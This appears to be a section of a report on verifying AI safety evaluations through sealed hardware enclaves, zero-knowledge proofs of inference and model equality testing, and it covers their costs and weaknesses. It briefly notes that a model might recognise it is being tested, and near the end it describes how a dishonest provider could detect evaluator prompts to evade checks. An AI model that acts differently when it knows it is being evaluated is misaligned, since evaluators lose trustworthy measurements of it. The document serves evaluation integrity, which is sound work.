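Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown that enclaves cause. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, sealed models ran almost as fast as unsealed ones on the next generation of chips. Microsoft already sells a service of this kind, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

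In November 2026 Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute, reported what they believe is the first test of one organization's secret model on another's secret questions. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. In the new test, they loaded Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and hidden AILuminate prompts that no model had processed into an enclave. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the answers and graded them. The Singapore institute ran a separate private test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

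This largely solves Epoch's problem of having to send FrontierMath questions to developers' servers. The pilot demonstrates a method, but the researchers published no scores, so readers can't learn anything about Gemini's safety from it.

The pilot also required AVERI to trust Google more than the design intends. Each side's code may contain trade secrets, so the design lets both sides hide parts of their code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Google's code to meet this rule was too much work, and AVERI agreed to proceed without the rewrite. AVERI had to trust that Google's hidden code would not leak AVERI's prompts.

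An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The same test would be much more convincing on another company's cloud.

### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For a safety test, the developer would prove that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer.

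In a common approach, software turns the calculation into a long list of equations and commits the developer to every intermediate value. It then combines the equations into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere only if all of them hold. A polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere can equal zero at no more than *d* points. If the software checks one of *q* possible points at random, a false calculation will pass with probability at most *d*/*q*, which is negligible when *q* is large enough. Random masking hides the model's weights from the person checking.

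In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues first demonstrated the method for test results on many kinds of model. They made a proof for each answer and combined the proofs into a certificate for the whole test. This worked only on tiny models. Their largest language model had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 2,781 seconds.

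They suggested two ways to save money. A company can answer customers immediately and supply the proof later, or prove only the answers that somebody challenges. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of catching it.

Proving times have since fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) considered such proofs impractical for commercial use, citing 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. In the same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick.

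| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About nine seconds for each 1,024-token stretch of text, in batches of 24 |

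The systems used different hardware and prove different things, so the table shows only a rough trend. By default, FlashProve checks one token, the model's most likely next word after the stretch of text. Solberg, who has a competing system, says FlashProve can check a whole stored reply by a looser standard but doesn't check random sampling. Sable proves every token of a reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop. It does not hide the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so it suits only open models.

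Proving text with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. That would be impractical for every customer's conversation but manageable for a test. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. A suite of 12,000 prompts of that length would then cost about $770 and take 13 days on one GPU, or less than a day on 20. If a second language model graded the answers, the developer would have to prove the grader's work as well.

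A harder problem is that the proofs apply to a modified model. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can change slightly with the hardware and the number of users being served. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so Solberg converted the model to integer arithmetic. The converted model's most likely next word matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. For the newer models Solberg tried, scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of the originals', but refusals may have changed more. Unless the company also serves the converted model to customers, the proof still covers a different version from the one they use.

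In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from ordinary, unconverted services. One such proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the company commits to the whole calculation and then reveals a few paths through it for checking. Committing takes milliseconds, but a spot check gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

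Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve mainly as protection against a middleman who swaps in a cheaper model or tampers with the replies. The company also suggests the proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the company calls the work "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

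### Checking a model by its answers

Outsiders can look for a swapped model without the company's help. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets could have come from the same source. The test compares many answers to each prompt because a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

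The researchers measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their text matches. If *R* is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, *S* the average between two from the service, and *B* the average between one of each, the test calculates *R* + *S* − 2*B*. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 20, the result is 0 and there is no sign of a swap. If they match at only 15, the result is 10. The researchers then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

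With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically caught quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. It almost always caught a switch to an unrelated model. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may have quantized the model or made a mistake in its settings, but most of the companies had not disclosed any change. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. It passed every test.

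The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which limits its use on closed models. An outside evaluator could get around this by saving a few hundred answers from the version it tested before release. After release, it could send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers to find out whether the model had changed. The evaluator would need to use the same settings both times, and the comparison would also flag legitimate improvements to the model.

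A dishonest company could try to recognize the evaluator's prompts and use the advertised model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) therefore argues that a good test must work even when the company takes countermeasures. A company could also swap the model for only some requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used equality testing to show that an unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from OpenAI's, but warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as honest. Equality testing is best used as an inexpensive way to flag possible substitution.

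### True scores from bad tests

Even a perfect proof can certify a misleading result. An enclave would sign the 41% score from the invented virology test, and everyone could confirm it, but the score would still be misleading because of the model's refusals. South and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate is only as useful as the evaluation it certifies.

If the signed test code includes the prompts, tools and number of attempts used to elicit the model's capabilities, the developer can't misreport them, which is an improvement on most system cards. But a determined attacker might still elicit more from the model than the test did, and the model might still recognize that it is being tested.

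Developers could also run a sealed test many times and publish only the best result. A public log would stop this if the enclave recorded the start of every run before anyone saw a score, because readers could then see which runs had no published result. The log would not include tests that the developer ran outside the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on sealed hardware, including some that infer secrets from a chip's observable behaviour and some that interfere with its memory. Attestations identify the software version, so the parties can reject one with a known flaw, but this doesn't protect them from unreported flaws. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the weights or the questions, since they would need to break only one of the chips.

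### How soon developers could use it

Sealed hardware is the closest to practical use. A developer could probably use it now to run single-question tests, including many refusal tests, on a model that fits on one GPU. The largest models run on many connected chips, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their system to these. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Agent tests would be harder still, because the model needs tools and sometimes internet access, and each outside connection is a possible leak.

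Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use, though progress since 2024 makes long forecasts unwise. The longest text was 16,384 tokens in Sable and 1,024 in FlashProve, while an agent may process millions of tokens in one task. Developers would also have to serve users the exact model version covered by the proof. For now, the proofs would be most useful for spot checks on short answers from open models.

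The best next step would be to run the same hidden test suite on several companies' models, in enclaves that none of those companies hosts. Developers could keep their weights secret and the organizer could keep its questions secret, while readers could check every score. Evaluators could also use the enclaves to test helpful-only models without getting a copy of the weights, provided that the enclaves released only scores and a few reviewed samples.
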